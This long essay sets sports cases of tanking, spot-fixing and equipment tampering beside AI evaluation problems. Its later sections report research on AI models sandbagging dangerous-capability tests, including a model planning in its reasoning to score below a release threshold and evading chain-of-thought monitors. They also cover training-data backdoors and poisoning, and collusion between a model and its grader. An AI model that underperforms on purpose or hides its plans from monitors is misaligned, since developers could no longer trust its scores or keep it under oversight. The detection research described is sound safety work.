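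For the 2016 Olympics, the federation kept the groups but added a second draw. Group winners took their places in the bracket, and officials drew lots to decide which runner-up each would face, as BWF (2016) explained before the tournament. The federation's secretary general said this would "eliminate any player's thoughts about actively trying to lose", but that was too confident. If a very strong pair finishes second in its group, a group winner may face it in the quarter-final, but another runner-up cannot. A pair that learns of this before its last group match may therefore still prefer to finish second, although it can no longer know whom it will play.

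Slate proposed letting the group winners choose their opponents in a random order, so that finishing first would never seem worse than finishing second. It conceded that a team sure of its place might still lose to a weak opponent in order to knock out a stronger rival.

### Effort or performance

The badminton players repeatedly served into the net, so it was obvious that they weren't trying. *Tennis* (2019), a commentary by the law firm Norton Rose Fulbright, describes two rules that tennis has for less obvious cases. The Grand Slam tournaments require players to use their best efforts to win and can fine them up to $20,000 if they don't. In the first round, the referee can also fine a player whose performance falls short of the "required professional standard", up to their entire prize money for the round.

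The rulebook lists five things for the referee to consider under the professional-standard rule: whether the player finished the match, competed in the two to three weeks before the tournament, retired from the previous tournament, entered with a protected or special ranking, or breached the best-efforts rule. Most of these concern fitness. First-round losers at a Grand Slam earn a lot of money, so an injured player has a reason to turn up, lose quickly and collect it. The Grand Slams began to offer half of the prize money to unfit players who withdrew shortly before the first round, so these players lost less money by staying away.

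At Wimbledon in 2019, Bernard Tomic lost 6–2, 6–1, 6–4 to Jo-Wilfried Tsonga in 58 minutes. Tomic finished the match without a code violation and told reporters he had played as well as he could. The referee still fined him £45,000, all of his prize money, for falling below the professional standard. Tomic appealed and lost.

Under the best-efforts rule, an official would have had to show that Tomic could have played better and chose not to. Under the professional-standard rule, the referee only has to compare the performance with what a professional should produce. That makes the rule easier to apply, but it can punish a player who tried and wasn't good enough. Anna Tatishvili lost 6–0, 6–1 at the French Open the same year, in her first tournament since an injury in October 2017. She was also fined all her prize money, but she got the fine overturned on appeal. Her long absence was an obvious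 reason, other than lack of effort, for a poor performance.

A performance standard is therefore suitable for deciding whether to pay for or rely on a result, but failing to meet it is much weaker grounds for accusing a contestant of losing deliberately.

### Teams that want to lose

A team's management can reduce the team's chances of winning without asking any player to play badly, by resting good players, using them in the wrong positions or trading them away. The usual motive is the draft, the yearly process in which clubs choose new players. Leagues often let the weakest clubs choose early so that they can catch up, but this also gives a club that is out of contention a reason to lose.

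Melbourne won only four matches in the 2009 season of the Australian Football League. Under the rules of the time, the club would not have received an extra pick at the very top of the draft if it had won a fifth. The league investigated and announced in February 2013 that the club had not set out to lose. It still fined Melbourne A$500,000 and suspended two men for conduct prejudicial to the competition. Chris Connolly, who had run the football department, received a one-year ban, and Dean Bailey, the former coach, received 16 weeks. The case against Connolly centred on comments at a staff meeting about the value of the extra pick.

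The decision is consistent because the charge did not depend on a thrown match. Officials who suggest that losing would be useful can damage confidence in a competition even if the team keeps trying. A league that punishes them without finding a deliberate loss should still say exactly what they did, because otherwise the lesser charge becomes a way to convict people of tanking without proof.

Brian Flores, a former coach of the Miami Dolphins, alleged that the team's owner, Stephen Ross, had offered $100,000 for each defeat in the 2019 season. The National Football League's investigation found in August 2022 that the Dolphins had not lost on purpose. It found that Ross had repeatedly said that draft position should take priority over the team's record, but that the $100,000 remark was not a serious offer. The league fined Ross $1.5 million, suspended him for about two and a half months,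 and took two draft picks from the team. Those penalties were for improper contact with the quarterback Tom Brady and the coach Sean Payton while they were under contract elsewhere, so the case is not a precedent for punishing unproven tanking.

The National Basketball Association (NBA) has been more willing to infer a club's intent from how it used its players. In 2023 it fined the Dallas Mavericks $750,000 for resting players in a game that still mattered. Losing improved the club's chances of keeping a draft pick it would otherwise have owed to another team. The league found that the club wanted to lose, but did not find that the players on the court had stopped trying.

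In February 2026 the NBA fined the Utah Jazz $500,000 over two games. According to the league's announcement, reproduced in Eurohoops' *NBA fines Utah Jazz and Indiana Pacers, vows further action*, the Jazz took off Lauri Markkanen and Jaren Jackson Jr. before the fourth quarter and did not bring them back, although both could have continued and the outcome was still in doubt. CBS Sports' *NBA fines Jazz $500,000 and Pacers $100,000 over roster management* reports that Utah was seven points ahead of Orlando when the quarter began and lost 120–117. The Jazz won the other game, against Miami, but the fine covered it too because the league was judging the decision to remove the players, not the result.

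Since September 2023, the NBA has had a participation policy to stop clubs from holding out their stars. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Tankers beware* (2026) notes that the Utah Jazz appeared to have found a loophole in it. The policy uses appearances as a proxy for effort, and Markkanen and Jackson did play, though not when it mattered most. The league charged the Jazz with conduct detrimental to the league instead of a breach of the policy. The Indiana Pacers were a simpler case because they held three starters out of a game entirely, and the league fined them $100,000 under the policy itself.

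### Moving the reward for losing

Fines did not remove the incentive to lose. Five teams won less than 18 percent of their games after the mid-season break in 2026, which had never happened before, according to WTOP's *NBA’s board of governors passes anti-tanking changes to draft lottery*. In May the owners voted 29–1 to change how the league allocates draft picks, starting with the 2027 draft.

The NBA uses a weighted lottery to decide which team picks first in the draft. Under the previous system, each of the three worst teams had a 14 percent chance of the first pick, and the chance fell with every place up the table. The new lottery has 37 balls for 16 teams. The league has 30 teams in two conferences. The top six in each conference go straight to the playoffs, and the next four enter a short play-in tournament for the remaining places. The other ten teams qualify for neither.

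| Finishing position | Teams | Balls each | Total balls | Chance of first pick, each |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Three worst records | 3 | 2 | 6 | 5.4% |
| Other teams outside the play-in | 7 | 3 | 21 | 8.1% |
| Ninth and tenth in each conference | 4 | 2 | 8 | 5.4% |
| Losers of the games between seventh and eighth | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2.7% |
| All lottery teams | 16 | | 37 | 100% |

Each chance is a team's number of balls divided by 37, so three balls give 3/37, or 8.1 percent.

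Losing no longer improves the worst teams' chance of the first pick. Under the old odds, a team that dropped from fourth-worst to third-worst raised its chance from 12.5 to 14 percent. Now the same drop lowers it from 8.1 to 5.4 percent. Between fourth-worst and tenth-worst, an extra defeat usually makes no difference, whereas the old odds rose from 3 percent for the tenth-worst team to 12.5 percent for the fourth-worst. The lower odds for the bottom three are partly offset because those teams cannot fall below the 12th pick, as Hoops Rumors explains. The other lottery teams do not have this protection.

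The incentive to lose has moved to the edge of the play-in places. A team that drops from tenth to eleventh in its conference goes from two balls to three, and its chance of the first pick rises from 5.4 to 8.1 percent. In that part of the old table, the chances of neighbouring teams differed by about one percentage point or less. The lottery now decides all 16 picks, so the extra ball helps throughout the draw. A team with three balls has roughly a 32 percent chance of a top-four pick, compared with 22 percent for a team with two.

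Whether that is worth losing on purpose depends on what the team gives up. The tenth-placed team must win two play-in games in a row to reach the playoffs, so if it has an even chance in each, it has a one-in-four chance of getting there. Many clubs would prefer that chance to an extra ball, but a club with an injured star might not. Ziller (2026), in *Watching for drop-outs*, expects some teams to drop out of the race on purpose, since clubs have already done so to protect draft picks. The Mavericks did much the same in 2023.

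Early signs are good. Engelmann (2026) wrote on 1 December, in *The Lottery Math That Could Shut Down the NBA Trade Deadline*, that more teams seemed to be trying to win than in recent years, while agreeing that eleventh in the conference was now the best place to finish. But clubs have usually started tanking in the second half of the season, so December is too early to know. The owners evidently did not expect the new odds to be enough, since the league also has new powers to reduce a tanking team's lottery odds or move its pick. theScore reports that fines could reach $10 million.

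### Who is to blame

In the badminton case, where the competition rewarded losing, some commentators blamed the organiser rather than the players. The philosopher Julian Savulescu argued in *Philosophy and the Badminton Scandal*, a post on Oxford University's Practical Ethics blog, that the players were following a strategy and that the federation should change the draw. He thought a rule that competitors must try to win was absurd, like a law that spouses must try to love each other. Gill (2012) similarly concluded in the *New Statesman*'s *Badminton scandal* that something is wrong with the game if the best tactics for winning gold get a player disqualified.

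Savulescu also argued that officials could condemn the badminton players only by treating intended harm to one's own chances as worse than foreseen harm, a distinction he rejects. The skier Alberto Tomba once joked about partying until 3 a.m. during the Olympics. He could foresee that this would hurt his chances, but nobody would disqualify him for it.

Practical Ethics' *The Philosophy of Bad Badminton* (2012), a reply on the same blog, agrees that the draw was badly designed, and adds that the federation had a reason to shift the blame because it both wrote the format and judged the players. But the reply defends the disqualifications. The rule required best efforts to win "a match", so trying to win the tournament was no excuse. The reply also denies that the case depends on intention. It argues that if a pair had spent the match sunbathing in a corner of the court, not wanting to lose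 but knowing that they would, the spectators would have been cheated just as much, and officials could reasonably disqualify the pair.

The sunbathing example answers Savulescu's argument about intention, but it doesn't settle how much holding back is acceptable, since every athlete sometimes saves energy. At the 2008 Olympics, Argentina's football team had already qualified from its group when it left Lionel Messi out of the starting line-up for the last group match. The Christian Science Monitor's *Olympics* calls this tactics, because the players on the field still tried to win, and did, 2–0. It draws the line at playing to lose. That distinction works well for players, who can be expected to compete with whatever team the coach selects, but less well for the Jazz, whose coaches chose the line-up.

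Tanking leaves no contest to win when both sides want to lose, and it can hurt people who have no share in the eventual gain. Defenders who compare it to sacrificing a chess piece to win the game, with a tournament or season as the larger game, overlook both problems. Robert Simon, who defended some strategic fouls, objected in Oxford University Press's *Let's tank tanking* that tanking exploits spectators, players and coaches. A coach may lose a job over defeats the owner wanted, and a player may be traded before the draft pick arrives.

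The organiser can be at fault for creating a bad incentive while the competitor is at fault for breaking a rule. The badminton federation created a foolish bracket, and eight players broke a best-efforts rule that clearly applied to each match. The bad bracket is a reason for a lighter penalty, and perhaps for an outside judge. But if there is no best-efforts rule, the organiser has little basis for punishing a competitor who accepts the reward on offer.

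### Sandbagging

The AI counterpart of tanking is sandbagging, a model's deliberate underperformance on a test. It is usually a concern in tests of dangerous skills. Before releasing a model, developers may test whether it could help someone build a weapon or break into computer systems, and they may restrict or retrain it if it does well. A model could therefore avoid these measures by scoring low, much as a team can get a better draft pick by losing.

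The NBA and AI developers also face a similar dilemma as organisers. The NBA could end the incentive to lose by giving every team the same lottery odds, but then the draft would do less to help weak teams. Developers could ignore the results of dangerous-skills tests, but that would defeat the purpose of running them. Since neither can easily remove the reward for a low score, both need some way to detect withheld effort.

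Meinke and colleagues at Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, published an early experiment in *Frontier Models are Capable of In-context Scheming* (2024). They gave models multiplication problems and a file describing what would happen after the test. The file gave a reason to do well in one version and a reason to do badly in the other, such as a warning that a high score would lead developers to remove some of the model's abilities. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 99 percent of the problems correctly when it had a reason to do well and 34 percent when it had a reason to do badly. OpenAI's o1 dropped from 82 to 62 percent.

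This is strong evidence of withheld effort because the problems stayed equally hard and only the consequences changed. Sports tribunals cannot run a comparable test, since nobody could make Tomic replay the same match against Tsonga for a larger prize. The experiment is weaker evidence of how often models sandbag in practice, because the researchers gave them a reason to do it. In a 2025 study by Apollo Research and OpenAI, *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, OpenAI's o3 read that a model with a high chemistry score might not be released, and in its written reasoning it planned to get enough questions wrong to stay below the threshold.

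A model's written reasoning is the most direct evidence of whether it was trying, but a model may not write its plan down. Li, Phuong and Siegel (2025), in *LLMs Can Covertly Sandbag on Capability Evaluations Against Chain-of-Thought Monitoring*, told models to underperform on dangerous-skills tests while a second model read their reasoning for signs of sandbagging. When the leading models succeeded in underperforming, the monitor missed it 16 to 36 percent of the time, so a transcript with no signs of sandbagging doesn't prove that the model was trying.

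A very low score is sometimes evidence that a model failed on purpose. On a test with 100 questions and four options for each, a model that knows nothing will get about 25 right by guessing. It would get 10 or fewer only about once in 7,000 attempts. A score that low almost certainly means that the model recognised many of the right answers and avoided them, or that something reversed the marking. This check would miss a more careful sandbagger, which would aim for the score of a weaker but honest model.

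*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), from the UK AI Security Institute and collaborators, tested whether investigators could detect sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance. One team trained five models, some of which underperformed under certain conditions. A second team could not reliably work out which ones were sandbagging. Methods that looked only at the models' answers failed when a sandbagger imitated a weaker model well. Methods that examined the models' internal workings looked more promising but were also unreliable.

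Training was better at recovering the hidden ability. After training on a single correct demonstration of the task, the sandbagging models consistently returned to full performance. One example is too little to teach a difficult skill, so a large jump suggests that the model already had it. But some of the honest models also improved, perhaps because they had misunderstood the format or could do more than their first answers showed. The method is therefore better for finding out what a model can do than for deciding whether it was holding back on purpose.

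In *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models* (2024), Tice and colleagues added small random changes to the numbers that determine a model's behaviour. This normally makes a model worse, but some sandbagging models improved, probably because the changes disrupted the underperformance more than the skill. An improvement is therefore a reason to suspect sandbagging, but a model that doesn't improve may still be sandbagging.

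A judge can often avoid accusing a contestant of not trying, as the tennis referee did with Tomic. Similarly, a developer can refuse to rely on a low score if the model does much better on closely related tasks, without deciding whether it meant to fail. False alarms matter less here because an honest model only goes through another round of testing, whereas Tatishvili's cost her a month's wages and more until she appealed. To claim that the model sandbagged, the developer needs evidence that it could do the task and that the likely consequences changed how it performed, since refusals, a misread format and a limit on answer length can also produce a low score.

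The judge should also ask who wasn't trying. Developers can get a reassuring result by testing a capable model with poor instructions or without the tools it would have in normal use. The model may then be trying as hard as the Mavericks' players were, even though its developer prefers a low score.

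## Check whether part of the contest was produced to order

Mohammad Amir was clearly trying at Lord's in August 2010. The 18-year-old Pakistan fast bowler took six wickets in England's only innings. He also deliberately bowled two no-balls when the players' agent had told him to. A judge who checked only for effort would have found nothing wrong.

### Three no-balls at Lord's

Mazhar Mahmood, a reporter for the British newspaper *News of the World*, posed as a betting syndicate's representative to win the trust of the agent, Mazhar Majeed. The Court of Arbitration for Sport's *Salman Butt v. International Cricket Council (ICC)* (2013) describes what followed. Mahmood first paid £10,000 for advance notice of no-balls in the previous match, at the Oval. Majeed called them off because the coach had just spent half an hour talking to the bowlers about the runs they were giving away. Majeed then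 promised that the captain, Salman Butt, would bat through six balls without scoring and tap the pitch as a signal, but Butt did neither.

On 25 August, the night before the Lord's match, Mahmood handed over the £140,000, a deposit for information about future fixes. Majeed named three no-balls to prove he could arrange fixes. Amir would bowl one on the first ball of the third over (a set of six balls), and Asif would bowl one on the last ball of the tenth. Amir would bowl the third no-ball on the last ball of his first over to a right-handed batsman.

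The first two no-balls came exactly as Majeed had said. Rain then stopped play, so Majeed told Amir that night to bowl the remaining one on the third ball of his third full over the next morning, and Amir did. Butt bowled none of the three, but only he, as captain, could guarantee who would be bowling at the right time.

The ICC, cricket's world governing body, charged all three players, and its tribunal found them guilty in February 2011. It banned Butt for ten years, five of them suspended, and Amir for five years, the minimum. The tribunal described the no-balls as a "trial run" to show that Majeed had players under his control. Amir withdrew his appeal to CAS, and Butt contested only the length of his ban. CAS upheld the ban and called it lenient for a captain who had organised the fix.

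An English jury convicted Butt and Asif of conspiracy to cheat at gambling and conspiracy to accept corrupt payments. *Dramatic day as Pakistan trio face sentence* (2011), a reporter's account from the court, says Amir and Majeed had already pleaded guilty. Butt received two and a half years in prison and Asif one year. LCCSA's *R v Amir : R v Butt* (2011), a short case summary, reports that the Court of Appeal considered Amir's and Butt's cases in November 2011 and held that such serious criminal acts called for criminal punishment.

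### Why naming the ball matters

Fast bowlers often overstep by accident, so a no-ball alone is hardly evidence of a fix. A no-ball that someone has named in advance is much stronger evidence. Suppose a bowler oversteps once in every 60 deliveries. The chance that three named deliveries will all be no-balls is then

1/60 × 1/60 × 1/60 = 1/216,000.

The statistician Frank Duckworth put the odds at 512,000 to 1, which corresponds to a rate of one in 80. Asif's lawyers argued that his own rate should be one in 30. Even if that rate applied to both bowlers, three predictions would all be correct by luck only once in 27,000 attempts.

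The multiplication assumes that one no-ball doesn't make another more likely, which is doubtful. The Court of Arbitration for Sport's *Bulletin 2013 2* (2013), which prints extracts from the ruling on Asif, gives his record as 58 no-balls in 5,171 deliveries, 24 of them in a single match. A slippery run-up or a lost rhythm can evidently produce a cluster. But even if conditions at Lord's had raised both bowlers' rates to one in ten, the chance of three correct predictions would still have been only one in 1,000.

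The rain also affects the calculation, because Majeed's original list named only two of the deliveries that became no-balls. If one delivery in 60 is a no-ball, the chance of naming two correctly by luck is one in 3,600. His failed promise at the Oval also counts against him as a forecaster, since anyone who makes enough predictions will get some right, but he had made far fewer than 3,600.

These odds make luck a poor explanation, but they don't identify who took part. Asif's main defence was that Butt had told him to run faster just before the delivery, which upset his rhythm and made him overstep. On that account, the fix was real and Majeed's prediction was sound, but Asif knew nothing about it.

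CAS accepted that this was possible in theory and then looked for signs of it. Asif's run-up took almost exactly as long as his previous one. He showed no annoyance with Butt afterwards, and 28 of his faster deliveries in the match were legal. He had overstepped by only about two inches, compared with Amir's nine and twelve, but CAS thought a bowler with his control could do that on purpose. Phone records showed that Butt tried to reach him on the evening Majeed named the deliveries. According to the Pakistani newspaper Dawn, CAS said it was satisfied "beyond reasonable doubt" that Asif had joined the conspiracy.

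### The baseball convictions

On 7 December 2026 a federal jury in Brooklyn convicted Emmanuel Clase, a relief pitcher for the Cleveland Guardians, of conspiring with gamblers to throw certain pitches outside the strike zone. It convicted his teammate Luis Ortiz of a money laundering conspiracy but acquitted him on three other counts, according to News 12's *Cleveland Guardians pitchers Emmanuel Clase and Luis Ortiz convicted in gambling conspiracy* (2026). The case centred on 20 pitches, 18 of them Clase's. Prosecutors said gamblers won at least $460,000.

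Inquisitr's *Brooklyn jury finds Guardians' Emmanuel Clase guilty on all 4 conspiracy counts* (2026) lists the other three charges as conspiracies to commit wire fraud, honest services fraud and bribery to influence sporting contests. The jury cleared Ortiz of all three, so its verdict does not establish that he agreed to rig a pitch.

The pitches themselves were much weaker evidence than the no-balls at Lord's. A "ball" in baseball is a pitch outside the strike zone that the batter doesn't swing at, and pitchers throw them often. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Indictment* (2025) describes a bettor who bet that eight particular Clase pitches would be balls (or hit the batter) and was right about seven. These bets resemble Majeed's list because they were timed predictions, made before the pitches were thrown. But if 40 percent of such pitches are balls, a bettor with no inside information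 would get at least seven out of eight right about once in 120 tries. That is suspicious, but thousands of people bet on baseball, so somebody will do it honestly.

The prosecution therefore depended heavily on messages, money transfers and testimony from gamblers who said they had received tips. Clase's defence argued that the supposed code words in the messages, such as "roosters" for pitches, referred to cockfighting, which is legal in the Dominican Republic, but the jury evidently did not believe this.

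### Rules that cover part of a match

A rule against fixing results would not have covered what Amir, Asif or Clase did. The ICC's code therefore forbids contriving or improperly influencing "the result, progress, conduct or any other aspect" of an international match. A player can break this rule without profiting. Nobody proved beyond reasonable doubt that Butt had received money for the no-balls, but CAS held that this made no difference to his guilt.

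A separate article of the code covers a player who makes sure that an incident happens, knowing that someone has bet on it and expecting a reward. Butt pointed out that this offence required more proof than the one he had committed but carried a minimum ban of two years rather than five. The ICC replied that the lesser article was meant for trivial matters, such as how many players come out after tea in short-sleeved jumpers. CAS accepted this explanation but found the drafting confusing. The jumper example shows that a sport may want its rules to cover even things that don't affect play, because a player who sells advance knowledge of them has begun dealing with gamblers.

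The Macolin Convention covers the course of a match too, and the Council of Europe's explanatory report describes manipulation as removing "all or some of the uncertainty" of a competition. The current Tennis Anti-Corruption Program, professional tennis's code against fixing, forbids players from contriving the outcome or any other aspect of an event.

Tennis also shows that a "part" can be so large that selling it comes close to selling the result. The Serbian player David Savic offered another player money to lose the first set of a match. The offer failed, but CAS upheld his life ban in 2012. A player who gives away the first set of a best-of-three match can still try hard in the other two and win. But if the two players are equally likely to win any set, giving away the first cuts that player's chance of winning the match from 50 to 25 percent.

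### The record was accurate

Asif's front foot landed over the line. The umpire saw it and called a no-ball, the scorer gave England a run, and Asif bowled an extra delivery. Nobody recorded anything that hadn't happened. If Majeed had instead paid the umpire to call a no-ball on a fair delivery, the scorebook would have been wrong, and this would have been a case of interference with the referee.

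Spot-fixing is therefore not the sporting equivalent of measurement tampering. It is not specification gaming either, because the laws of cricket did not reward Asif for overstepping. His no-ball gave the other side a run, and his reason for bowling it lay entirely outside the match.

One of the two things that did change was whom the act served. According to the indictment, in May 2025 Clase threw a pitch outside the strike zone as arranged, but the batter swung at it. The umpire scored this pitch correctly too, as a strike, and the bettors lost about $4,000. When one of them complained with a gruesome joke image, Clase replied with a picture of a sad puppy, although Cleveland had won the game.

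Producing an event to order also changes what it is evidence of. A coach who sees a no-ball normally concludes that the bowler misjudged the run-up or strained for extra speed. Asif bowled his to order, so it supported neither conclusion. Similarly, a ball that a pitcher throws to order is not evidence of poor control, and may even show very good control.

### Does a score presuppose an honest contest?

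Someone could object that this account takes too narrow a view of a score. People read a scorecard as the result of two teams competing, and for one delivery Asif was not competing with England. England got a run that came from neither its batsmen's skill nor any weakness in Pakistan's play. On this view, spot-fixing corrupts the score even if every entry is correct.

People's reactions to these cases support the objection. In *All Bets Are Off*, the barrister Smith says it would be hard to argue that only match-fixing undermines sporting integrity. Also, once spectators know that a team sold three deliveries, they have reason to wonder about its other strange moments, including the honest ones.

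The objection is right that the score has lost some of its value as evidence, but this is a less convincing reason to put a fixed no-ball and a false no-ball in the same category. By the same reasoning, the badminton pairs who served into the net corrupted the score, and so does anyone who plays without caring about the outcome. "Corrupting the score" would then cover almost every kind of bad faith, and a judge could no longer use the term to decide what needs repair. A better camera on the bowling line can correct an umpire's mistake, but it would only have confirmed that Amir overstepped. Catching Amir required information from outside the match, which came from a newspaper.

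The record was true, but some of the usual conclusions from it were false. How many conclusions fail depends on how much of the match was fixed. England won at Lord's by an innings and 225 runs, so three fixed no-balls cast no doubt on which side played better. Smith asks what the tribunal would have done if Pakistan had lost by two runs, and notes that a few fixed deliveries can easily decide a 20-over match, the short form of cricket. The scorebook would be just as accurate in those cases, but nobody could rely on the result.

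### Payoffs outside the task

An AI system has no use for a bribe, so the counterpart in AI training has to be some other benefit that the score doesn't measure. For example, a coding model might write an online payment form that works and rightly passes its tests, but also steer the user towards one company's payment service because someone who profits from that service slipped examples into the model's training data. The score accurately reflects whether the form works, but it doesn't show that part of the code was produced for somebody else.

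Unlike specification gaming, this behaviour is not explained by the score. The CoastRunners boat circled because circling earned points, and another agent trained on the same score might well learn to do the same. The coding model earns nothing on its tests by steering users to one supplier. If it were trained without the planted examples, the steering should disappear and the score should stay the same. A developer who can afford to retrain the model can check this directly, but no cricket tribunal could run a comparable check on Asif.

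Researchers have shown several times that such planting works. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave the year as 2024. Standard safety training did not reliably remove the behaviour. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Souly and colleagues found that about 250 planted documents were enough to make a model produce gibberish whenever a prompt contained a trigger phrase. Roughly the same number worked on models ranging from 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), even though the largest had trained on over 20 times as much ordinary text as the smallest.

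Inspecting the training data may not reveal a trait that the data passes on. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud and colleagues gave one model a preference for owls and had it write lists of numbers that did not mention them. A second model, built on the same base and trained on those lists, named the owl as its favourite animal about 60 percent of the time, up from 12 percent. The effect mostly vanished when the two models had different bases, so the danger is mainly limited to models that share one.

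In all these experiments the researchers planted the behaviour themselves, so the results show that it can be done, but not how often anyone does it for gain. In a fairly similar public incident in May 2025, Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, began answering unrelated questions with remarks about "white genocide" in South Africa. The company blamed an unauthorised change to Grok's instructions that told it to give a particular response on a political topic. Someone had evidently arranged for answers that users had not asked for, but did so by changing the instructions rather than the training data. No score was at stake, and the result was so clumsy that users noticed within hours.

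An arrangement between a model and the model that grades it is a less exact parallel to spot-fixing. Suppose a coding model includes an odd phrase in its comments, and the grader gives full marks to any code that contains it. The phrase is real and harmless, like a no-ball, but the mark is false, so this is closer to bribing the referee. It would count as spot-fixing only if the grader marked the code on its merits and the phrase served some other purpose, such as passing information to another copy of the model.

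There is little evidence of either kind of arrangement. In *AI Control* (2023), Greenblatt and colleagues had one copy of OpenAI's GPT-4 check code written by another, and tested ways to stop the two from using a secret signal to let sabotaged code through. They assumed that the copies might collude, but did not find them doing so unprompted. In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (2024), Panickssery, Bowman and Feng found that models tend to rate their own writing above that of others, and that this bias is stronger in models that are better at recognising their own writing. The bias requires no agreement. There seems to be no public case of a model and its grader reaching a bargain in ordinary training.

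One part of the sporting test does not carry over to AI. The Council of Europe objects to fixing because it removes uncertainty, and a match with a known outcome is worthless to spectators. AI developers, however, generally want to know in advance what their systems will do, and they routinely produce behaviour to order, such as when they train a chatbot to decline certain requests. A judge should therefore ask whether the people relying on the system knew about the arrangement and would have accepted it. A shop's own chatbot may recommend the shop's products without deceiving anyone, but a supposedly neutral adviser that recommends a hidden sponsor's products has a problem much like Clase's.

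Naming the event in advance is also a useful test for AI, and it works better there than in cricket. If investigators suspect that a phrase triggers security flaws, they can write down the prediction, then run the model hundreds of times with the phrase and hundreds of times without it. If a flaw appears in one program out of 60 without the phrase but in nearly every program with it, the difference is unlikely to be chance. A pattern noticed only after reading thousands of outputs is much weaker evidence, because any large collection contains strange coincidences. Investigators should test the pattern on new outputs before they accuse anyone.

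Even a successful prediction doesn't show who arranged the behaviour. A model with poisoned training data may be in the position Asif claimed to be in, overstepping on cue because of something another person did. CAS could reject his story by looking at his run-up and phone records. For a model, the equivalent evidence is where the training data came from and who could change it.

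## Check whether the referee, the instrument or the record was interfered with

When Asif overstepped at Lord's, the umpire saw his foot land over the line and called a no-ball, and the scorer recorded it. A judge looking for interference has to check each of these steps, because someone can corrupt one without corrupting the others.

### From the act to the recorded score

An act changes a score through a chain with five parts:

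1. the act, such as a defender's lunge at the ball
2. the event it causes, such as the ball hitting the defender's arm
3. what the scorer sees of the event
4. the scorer's judgement, such as a call of handball
5. the recorded score

An honest striker puts the ball in the net so that the referee will see a goal, award it and add it to the score. Wanting a higher score is therefore not a sign of interference. Interference occurs when an act changes what the scorer sees, how the scorer judges or what the record contains, other than through the event being scored. For example, someone could break into the scoreboard's software and add a goal that nobody scored.

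### Approved suits, altered overnight

On 7 March 2025, the day before the men's large hill event at the Nordic World Ski Championships in Trondheim, staff of the Norwegian ski jumping team altered the suits of Marius Lindvik and Johann André Forfang. A video showed them doing it on a sewing machine in a hotel room. According to DW, the head coach, Magnus Brevig, was present, and the staff added an extra seam with a stiffer thread. A larger suit gives a jumper more lift. In another DW article, Sören Müller, of a sports science institute in Leipzig, estimated that two more centimetres of circumference can add three to four metres to a jump.

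The International Ski and Snowboard Federation (FIS) had already approved these suits and fitted them with microchips. PlanetSKI's *Two Norwegian Ski Jumpers Accept Ban for Suit Tampering* (2025) reports that inspectors could find the changes only by tearing open the seams at the crotch. Officials disqualified both jumpers, and Lindvik lost a silver medal.

The officials measured Lindvik's jumps correctly and nobody interfered with the measurement, but the microchip still marked his suit as approved after the staff had changed it. Whether the Norwegians corrupted the score therefore depends on whether "the score" means the distance or the suit check. AI training often has several checks too. For example, a developer may run tests on a model's program and separately scan it for forbidden shortcuts. A model that hides a shortcut from the scan has corrupted the scan, even if the test results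 are right. The judge should therefore ask whether there was interference with each check.

Wearing an illegal suit does not always involve interfering with the inspection. At the 2022 Olympics, officials disqualified five ski jumpers in the mixed team event over their suits. One of them, Germany's Katharina Althaus, complained that the checks differed from those at earlier competitions, where nobody had objected to the same suit. Her suit may have broken the equipment rules, but nobody had interfered with the inspection, which found the problem.

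In January 2026 the FIS ethics committee fined Brevig, along with an assistant coach and a suit technician, and suspended all three for 18 months, according to Reuters' *Norway coaches hit with 18-month suspension over suit tampering at 2025 Worlds* (2026). The two jumpers accepted three-month bans. FIS did not charge the jumpers with knowing about the night-time adjustments, but said they should have asked about them.

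The suit rules may also be open to exploitation. According to Tips' *Missbrauch der Anzugregeln*, an Austrian news report from November 2026, the former Norwegian jumper Johan Remen Evensen fears that athletes will fall on purpose so they can replace damaged suits. Doing this would exploit the replacement rule, but the inspection would still work, and the new suit could be legal.

### Positive samples and spoiled samples

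The World Anti-Doping Code, which most international sports follow, treats a positive sample differently from interference with a sample. Under the principle of strict liability, an athlete whose sample contains a banned substance has broken the rules even without knowing it was there. The British skier Alain Baxter lost an Olympic bronze medal under the same principle in 2002, before the Code existed. He had used an American nasal inhaler without realising it contained a stimulant missing from the British version. CAS accepted that he had not tried to gain an advantage, but he did not get the medal back. Under the Code, intent and carelessness mainly affect the length of the ban.

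The Code defines tampering, by contrast, as intentional conduct that subverts doping control, such as bribing an official, preventing the collection of a sample or falsifying documents. In September 2018 testers collected blood from the Chinese swimmer Sun Yang. He disputed their credentials, and a guard broke the blood container's casing with a hammer. CAS banned Sun for eight years. A Swiss court annulled that decision over an arbitrator's apparent bias, and in 2021 a new CAS panel banned him for four years and three months. No laboratory analysed the blood, but CAS could still ban him because deliberately subverting a test is an offence whatever the result would have been.

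The two standards serve different purposes. A positive sample shows that an athlete competed with a drug in the body, which is unfair to the other competitors even if the athlete didn't know it was there. An accusation of tampering is about conduct, and a lost or damaged sample doesn't prove it because that can also happen by accident.

Interference can also come after the analysis. In 2019 the World Anti-Doping Agency obtained the database of the Moscow anti-doping laboratory and compared it with an earlier copy from a whistleblower. Someone had deleted or altered records of suspicious results, though the original analyses had not changed. Investigators could show this because the earlier copy was outside the laboratory's control. CAS imposed sanctions on Russia's anti-doping agency in 2020.

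AI researchers usually apply the term "measurement tampering" without requiring intent. If a robot knocks a camera out of position and its score rises, the developers should discard the score whether or not the robot meant to move the camera. They need evidence of intent only if they want to accuse the robot of something like tampering in the Code's sense.

### A penalty for a ball that hit the knee

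South Africa beat Senegal 2–1 in a World Cup qualifier on 12 November 2016. The Ghanaian referee, Joseph Lamptey, gave South Africa a penalty for handball by the defender Kalidou Koulibaly, but replays showed that the ball had hit Koulibaly's knee (DW, *World Cup qualifier to be replayed a year later*, 2017). FIFA banned Lamptey for life, and CAS upheld the ban. The panel relied on video and on betting patterns suggesting that some bettors knew in advance that the match would have at least three goals.

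FIFA (2017) then ordered a replay. Senegal won it 2–0, according to Sport24's *FIFA backs lifetime ban of disgraced ref Lamptey* (2018).

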